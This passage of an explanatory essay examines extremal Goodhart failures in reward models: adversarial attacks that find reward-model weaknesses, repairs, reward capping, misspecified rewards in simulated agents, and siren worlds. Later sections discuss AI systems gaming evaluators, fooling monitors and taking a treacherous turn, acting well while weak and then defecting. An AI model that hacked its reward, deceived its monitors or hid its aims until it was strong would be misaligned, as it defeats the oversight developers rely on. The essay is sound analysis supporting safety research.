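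On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Picking the most typical response beat picking the highest-scoring one, so the reward model made selection worse on those questions, and the penalty only partly offset this. A typical response is a sensible choice when the policy is usually right, or at least follows the required format, but it can't be much better than what the policy already writes. The method would also treat common flaws in the policy's responses as familiar.

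A more accurate predictor made the method slightly worse. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of smaller ones, but the method's accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80% with the full-architecture predictors, compared with 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can predict the reward model's numbers so well, even for unusual responses, that its errors no longer distinguish those responses from ordinary ones.

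### Training on responses that fool the reward model

A developer can find outputs that the reward model overrates and label them as bad, instead of avoiding unfamiliar outputs. This is a more targeted version of retraining on the policy's latest outputs. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to produce outputs that a target reward model overrates, with a second reward model to check their quality.

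If the target's score for a response is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacking policy's reward is

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. Responses below the threshold earn less than any response above it. Take two responses that the target scores at 1, and let λ be 10. If the second model also gives one of them 1, the attacker earns −9. If it gives the other −2, the attacker earns 21. The policy therefore learns to write responses that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. In a test without the threshold, the attack never succeeded.

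Bukharin and colleagues first tested their attack, Adv-RM, in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter proxies. They counted an attack as successful if the target model preferred the attacking response to an ordinary one and the gold model disagreed. On 128 prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99% of the time. A policy simply trained for three times the optimal duration succeeded 8% of the time, because it mostly wrote decent answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

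They then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model | Adv-RM success, human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Plain overoptimisation, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
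| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper summarises these results as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. Llama 405B's figure of 24% is much lower than the human figure for the same attacks. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may also fool AI judges, which would make the attacks look less successful than they were.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation.

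To fix the failure, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary response and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. No one had to check the labels, so some are probably wrong. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

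Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the experiment with a gold model, the peak gold score was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that the score fell less after the peak. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

The repair barely changed accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, raising it from 83.3% to 84.0%. This fits Liu and colleagues' point that a reward model has to be reliable on the responses optimisation will produce, and that accuracy on existing labels doesn't measure this. A developer comparing the two models by their benchmark scores would have seen almost no reason to make the repair.

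### Does resisting one attack mean resisting the next?

Bukharin and colleagues measured resistance by running Adv-RM again, so their result shows only that the reward model withstands Adv-RM. The longer training runs are better evidence of general robustness because ordinary reinforcement learning searches differently from Adv-RM. Still, they show only that reward hacking was delayed.

The 100-feature example suggests that whether a repair carries over to new attacks depends more on the variety of the attacks used in the repair than on their number. A text with all 50 units on a single positive feature scores +15, and so does a text that spreads them over all 50 positive features. Labelling the spread-out text as bad lowers all 50 weights, but labelling the concentrated text lowers only one, and an attacker can reach +15 again with any of the other 49. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks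 made Bukharin and colleagues' policies worse, and they suspect the attacks were too similar to one another.

Adv-RM also can't find a response that both of its reward models overrate, because it relies on the second model giving a lower score. Its attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one leading reward model to another, so developers can't rely on a shared list of known failures. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that it is fairly easy to collect examples of good responses but not feasible to list every way to fool a reward model.

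Results for Master-RM (the judge trained to reject near-empty answers) and the Qwen process reward model support this caution. Each model held up under one test but still accepted some worthless answers that a different search found.

### Capping the score

Capping the reward reduces what an optimiser can gain from a wildly inflated score. One common method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the response's score, then passes the difference through the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

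For the story about a girl and her dog, gibberish scored 43.75 and GPT-5's answer scored 30.63. With raw scores and β = 0.1, this 13-point lead multiplies the gibberish's odds against GPT-5's story by e¹³¹ under the ideal KL-penalised policy. If GPT-5's story is the reference, its reward is 0.5 and the gibberish's is almost exactly 1, so the factor falls to e⁵, or about 150. With that smaller factor, gibberish that the base policy writes once in a trillion responses would remain extremely rare.

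If rewards span a range of w, the ideal penalised policy makes any response at most e^(w/β) times as likely as the base policy does. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which gives the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000. Capping the reward also closes the loophole that heavy-tailed rewards create in the KL penalty, since a bounded score has no heavy tail.

The cap's protection depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, an optimiser favours the highest-scoring output however small its lead, and a cap changes the order of the scores only by creating ties. GRPO, in its usual form, limits the effect of large scores by dividing each response's lead over the group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above the average. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO with process reward models whose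 scores were already bounded, and their policies still reached high scores without solving problems.

A cap also discards information about good responses. A response that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995, so the policy gains almost no extra reward for the better response. Where the reward model is accurate, this slows real improvement.

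### Replacing the learned score with a check

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't extrapolate from human preferences, so it gives no reward to gibberish without the right answer, however unlike the training data the text is. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train reasoning in R1-Zero, a precursor of its 2025 reasoning model R1, rewarding correct answers and the required format. DeepSeek wrote that it avoided neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process.

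Exact rules can still reward the wrong thing. Carey describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly and hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. The game's score was exact and involved no learned model, but it measured racing poorly. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer with faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test but fail on inputs the tests leave out. These failures don't come from unfamiliar text, so a developer can often fix them by improving the rule.

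When training the final R1 model, DeepSeek still used learned reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation, where it had no rule that could capture people's preferences.

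## Is this the most dangerous way for a proxy to fail?

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous than regressional Goodhart because it can make further optimisation harmful. The claim that it is the most dangerous variant is harder to defend. Adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent exploits the proxy, may be worse, and an adversary can also exploit extremal failures. Experiments on trained systems support part of the case for ranking extremal failures worst, but the part that predicts catastrophe from much more capable systems relies on thought experiments and mathematical models.

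### Disappointment and damage

*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of the four variants, though also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy differs at all from the goal. The tail theorems support ranking it as the most benign, because when errors are independent of quality, at worst optimisation fails to improve quality.

Disappointment can still be expensive. If a company spends £3 million on a change it expects to earn £4 million, and the change earns £2 million, the company loses £1 million. But it could have avoided the loss by correcting the forecast for noise before deciding.

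*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, explains why this kind of correction is less reliable against extremal Goodhart. A Bayesian estimate combines an option's score with a prior, a set of expectations about which true values are likely. If the prior is realistic and someone can do the calculation, the estimate removes the predictable disappointment of regressional Goodhart. It would also deal with extremal Goodhart if the prior covered every way an extreme option could go wrong. However, a hard search picks the options that look best according to that prior, including any that look good only because of a gap in it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior could be trusted under those conditions, and they think a human's judgement certainly could not.

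The claim that losses can grow with optimisation has better experimental support than the rest of the case. In ratings by both human judges and gold reward models, quality rose and then fell as policies were optimised harder. The damage was minor, though, such as poor summaries and unsolved mathematics problems. Researchers also rarely separated the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text from other causes of the decline.

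### How much warning would there be?

Demski and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because an optimiser may behave very differently in a new context, often with little or no warning. The proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation.

For example, suppose three in every 10,000 responses contain a serious flaw, and the reward model scores those responses above all others. Best-of-n sampling then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n draws has the flaw.

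| Responses sampled (n) | Share of final answers with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

A developer who checked 100 final answers at n = 10 would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the developer then moved straight to n = 10,000, nearly every answer would be flawed. Good results under weak optimisation are therefore poor evidence about strong optimisation, even if the testing was honest and the sample representative.

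A developer who raised n in stages would get some warning. At n = 100, a check of 100 answers would find about three flawed ones. The danger depends on how large the steps are and whether somebody measures true quality after each step instead of watching the proxy score.

The experiments on reward models mostly found gradual declines. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores bend smoothly, and a developer with access to the gold score could have stopped near the peak. In the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues, the decline took hundreds of training steps. Averages can hide sudden changes on individual prompts, but these results don't suggest that a reward model's usefulness usually collapses all at once.

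### Why the highest-scoring option may be a strange one

Several older arguments give different reasons to expect extreme failures from a powerful optimiser. They concern hypothetical AI systems with broad powers.

The broadest idea here is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's perverse instantiation, in which a system fulfils its goal in a way that violates what its designers intended. The system might understand their intention perfectly well, but that won't change what it does if its objective gives the intention no weight.

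An unforeseen maximum is a narrower problem. Designers can try to check an objective by imagining which strategies would score well and making sure those are acceptable. But a more capable system can consider strategies the designers never thought of, so the true maximum may be one they didn't check.

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in 2016, makes a more specific claim about where that maximum tends to be. His example began with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the best way to maximise the number of smiles would be to fill space with microscopic smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of faces regardless of their size, and smaller faces use less material. A sheet that holds one face 20 centimetres across could hold about 40 billion faces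 one micrometre across.

The result is extreme because maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values, an observation Yudkowsky credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the only problem were that "smile" covers many kinds of object, a system picking one at random might choose something odd, but not necessarily the smallest smile physically possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a related result for proxies that omit features, assuming limited resources.

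Yudkowsky also argues that simple patches tend to fail. In his example, someone tells an AI system to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and it floods the building because its objective rewards more water. Each repair leaves another extreme option:

- If the designers forbid the system to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water.
- If they give full marks for any amount above four buckets, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

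The article presents this resistance to patches as a hypothesis and does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. The nearest evidence from trained systems is mixed. Bukharin and colleagues' repaired reward model withstood a repeat of the attack, which is better than the cauldron story suggests. But an AI judge that resisted one set of nonsense answers still accepted some that a new search found.

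For the same reasons, a good record might not carry over to a more capable system. Yudkowsky describes an agent that has learned to value human smiles. While it is weak, it can only produce smiles by making people happy, so it appears to work well. Once it can manufacture microscopic smiling faces, the same objective leads it to do that instead. The early tests were accurate, but only for the options the agent had at the time.

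### Abrupt changes in larger agents

The best direct test of this prediction used small simulated agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four environments and trained agents on each, varying the agents' number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They then compared the proxy reward with a true reward they had also specified. They call a sharp drop in true reward, together with a change in the agent's behaviour, a phase transition.

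| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell in larger agents | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward depended on commute times, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller agents merged normally, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. If 20 cars slow from 20 to 18 metres per second to let in one car that also travels at 18, the average speed is 18. If the merging car stops instead, the other 20 keep going at 20 and the average rises to about 19, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

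This is an example of extremal Goodhart if speed tracks commute times among ordinary ways of merging but not when cars are parked. But Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, and this was the only task where they found a negative correlation. A developer who could measure commute times in a few dozen runs might have spotted the problem. The other cases are better evidence that a proxy can look sound and still fail, because their correlations stayed clearly positive even when the agents exploited the proxy.

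The pandemic result is harder to call a failure. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because Pan and colleagues assumed that people would resent strict rules while few were visibly ill. Someone who cared less about political cost might prefer the larger agent's policy.

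Some agents became more capable without a larger network. In Riverraid, longer training on one flawed reward eventually lowered the true reward, although increasing the network's size did not. In the traffic environment, giving the agent finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Both results suggest that what matters is how many strategies an agent can find and carry out, which parameter count measures only indirectly.

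Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by its chance of ranking a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector on the pandemic task scored 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. All three detectors fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so a developer would not have known in advance which one to trust.

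These experiments are evidence that a more capable agent can suddenly do worse on the true reward. They don't show how often that happens in practice, since the researchers wrote the flawed rewards. Agents of different sizes were also trained separately, so an apparent jump could hide a more gradual change at sizes in between. None of the proxies was a network trained on preference pairs. When Gao and colleagues later optimised two sizes of language model against such a network, the larger one did not exploit it any sooner.

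### Gibberish is easy to reject

Optimised gibberish is the most striking example of a reward model failing on unfamiliar text, but it may be one of the least harmful. Anyone who reads it can see that something has gone wrong, so a developer can discard the output, stop the training run and retrain the reward model. A confident medical answer with a subtle error, however, could reach thousands of people before anyone notices.

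The exploits that ordinary training finds also support this objection. Most are readable, and some probably come from learned shortcuts, which are not extremal failures. If readable exploits are both more common and harder to spot, extremal Goodhart may not be the main danger in reward models today.

The usual reply is that the best-scoring option needn't look odd to whoever is judging it. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong imagines people searching through possible futures and choosing the one that best passes their inspection. A "siren world" looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering. Armstrong first supposes that a malicious AI designed it, then points out that no designer is needed, because a search through all possible worlds will include the siren world if it is possible.

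Armstrong argues that the search selects for how good a world seems, so it may not find a good world even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds. One might expect them to, because it should be easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and conceal it. He calls the worlds that the search selects "marketing worlds". They may contain no hidden malice, but everything in them helps them pass inspection. He compares two superintelligences, one looking after people who are really happy and the other controlling puppets that only appear to be. If an outside observer scores both worlds on visible happiness, the puppets can be made to score higher, because real people also spend time on things other than looking happy.

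The danger depends heavily on the size of the search. Suppose that one world in a billion is good, and that one in 10¹⁵ is a marketing world that outscores every good one. A search of 10¹¹ worlds would find about 100 good ones and have a one-in-10,000 chance of including a marketing world. A search of 10¹⁷ would include about 100 marketing worlds, so one of them would win. Choosing at random among the worlds that pass inspection would be much safer, since only about one in a million would be a marketing world. Quantilizers are based on similar reasoning.

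Armstrong also suggests searching only realistic options. If people face 25 important yes-or-no decisions, there are about 33 million combinations, so few that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. Because the decisions are important, there is a fair chance that one combination leads to a good future. The suggestion fails if one of the decisions is whether to turn on an AI system that is trying to pass the inspection.

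A commenter on the post objected that nobody can search through possible universes, and thought it more likely that a hostile AI would market itself as friendly. A reply in the same thread described a more practical version, in which people ask an AI system to simulate the consequences of its plan, glance at the result and approve it or not. Something similar can happen without any simulation when developers filter a reward model's outputs. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 responses that fool a reward model are gibberish, and the other one is plausible but wrong. A person who filters out all the gibberish removes most of the bad responses, which is useful, but the remaining ones are all plausible and therefore the hardest for people to recognise.

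The reply shows that extreme optimisation does not have to produce obvious nonsense, but not that plausible exploits are usually extremal or that a search of the necessary size is feasible. There is evidence of plausible exploits in trained systems, but marketing worlds remain a thought experiment.

### From bad answers to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that a catastrophic outcome takes competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly safe. A superintelligent robot maximising a random score for its camera images would do everything in its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

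Their definition of catastrophe uses these two cases as reference points. The higher is the best value a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The lower is the average value from perfectly optimising the best reward function that contains no such information. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two. By this standard, a chatbot that writes gibberish is merely useless. A coding agent that manages an electricity grid could do much worse, but only if it were good enough to get its changes accepted and to affect the grid.

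The paper gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Improving the objective enough to avoid this would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want, which the paper measures in bits. Under its definition, an objective can't contain more information about the designer's preferences than the message the designer used to convey them. A label on a preference pair carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit summarisation project carry at most about eight kilobytes in total.

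That figure understates how much information a reward model can have about human preferences, because its pretrained network has also learned about them from ordinary text. The pretraining data would have to count as part of the message too. We can't tell from the bit count alone whether all of that would be enough, because that depends on how complicated human preferences are.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that the industry's current methods produce. It is less clear how the results apply to a reward model that scores a single chat response, because the response is the policy's action and the results concern objectives that judge only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also assume an agent that maximises the proxy exactly and knows how its environment works, which real training does not come close to producing. They prove that limiting an agent's capabilities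 by the right amount avoids catastrophe and can still produce valuable outcomes.

The model therefore gives a reason to expect worse consequences from stronger agents, but it is not evidence that existing agents are close to the threshold. It also suggests that the amount of damage depends more on what the system can change than on which variant of Goodhart's law is responsible.

### Must a capable agent look for the highest score?

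Some alignment researchers object to the assumption that a capable agent will search for whatever its evaluator rates most highly. They distinguish between wanting a result and wanting a favourable evaluation of it. Suppose developers train an AI system to reduce a factory's pollution. If the system wants a low estimate from the monitoring software, it has a reason to look for ways to deceive the software, since that would serve it as well as cleaning up the factory. But if it wants less pollution, merely fooling the monitor achieves nothing it cares about.

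The second kind of agent would also have a reason to protect its judgement. It might think of a few plans, improve the most promising one and avoid lines of thought it expects to mislead it. Its standards could contain errors, but it would not be searching for them. On this view, a system doesn't have to pursue the reward used in its training, because reward only reinforces whatever produced the rewarded behaviour.

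Critics reply that developers still have to give the system the right goal. If they sometimes rewarded it when the monitor's reading fell but the pollution did not, it may have learned to aim for low readings. A capable system would then pursue that slightly wrong goal with all its ability. Defenders answer that a goal can be imperfect without being disastrous, just as two students can weigh learning and grades differently and both do well at school. The two sides disagree largely about how wrong a goal can be before strong optimisation makes the error matter.

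Yudkowsky separately points out that an agent that accepts any plan above a certain standard could still choose an extreme one if some step in its planning maximises something else, such as saving disk space. He adds that the agent might build a second agent that does maximise, since doing so could meet the standard. But he gives no reason to think that either problem is typical of trained networks.

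The objection doesn't affect the results for best-of-n, where the developer's procedure picks the highest-scoring response regardless of any goals the policy may have. The same is largely true of reinforcement learning during training. The objection does weaken the inference from those results to a future agent that plans against its own evaluator. The reward-model experiments measured what policies wrote, which doesn't establish what goals, if any, the policies had.

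### Adversaries can be harder to see

The argument that extremal Goodhart gives little warning applies even more strongly to adversarial Goodhart, as Demski and Garrabrant say. They expect regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart to appear in that order, at roughly successive levels of optimisation. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimisation won't exist until that optimisation is powerful enough to create it.

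*Goodhart Taxonomy* puts the "treacherous turn" in this category, where an AI system behaves well while it is too weak to take control, then stops once it is strong enough. Developers want a system that will always do what people want, but they can only select for one that does so during training. A system with other aims can pass that test on purpose. More testing of the same kind would not help, because such a system, unlike an extremal failure, can adapt to avoid being found.

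An adversary can also make harmless errors harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of this. In a simplified version with numbers, a score equals true quality, which is standard normal, plus an error of +2 or −2 with equal probability. Half the options have a hidden feature that the adversary wants, which is unrelated to quality or error. If a developer keeps only options that score above 3, about half of the options kept have the feature.

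Suppose the adversary acts first, removing options until the feature is present whenever the error is +2 and absent whenever it is −2. An option with the feature then needs a quality above 1 to pass, while an option without it needs a quality above 5. A quality above 1 is about 550,000 times as likely as one above 5, so practically everything the developer selects has the feature. The selected options still average the same quality as before, about 1.5, so a quality test would not detect the feature. If the feature is an instruction that does harm only after deployment, random error has helped the adversary get that instruction selected.

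Garrabrant points out that an adversary can more easily manipulate a few cases with extreme scores than all the ordinary ones, and an intensive search will then select those few. Ranking extremal and adversarial Goodhart as if they were separate dangers overlooks this connection. Reducing extremal errors would also remove some of an adversary's opportunities.

The remedies for extremal and adversarial Goodhart can conflict. Milder optimisation helps against extremal Goodhart. For adversarial Goodhart, Garrabrant tentatively suggests almost the opposite approach of choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. His example is a plan to reach Mars as fast as possible. A plan that secretly included building a hostile superintelligence might lose to a quicker one without it. But the quickest plan would probably involve acceleration that kills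 the passengers, and he stresses that he is not recommending the approach.

The main reason to worry about extremal Goodhart first is that it requires only an imperfect proxy and a strong enough search. The treacherous turn also requires a system that has hidden aims and can act on them strategically. If such a system exists, it is probably the greater danger, because it can respond to the developer's precautions. The AI incidents documented in 2026, in which capable agents acted outside the limits of their tests, resemble adversarial Goodhart more than a learned score failing on unfamiliar text.
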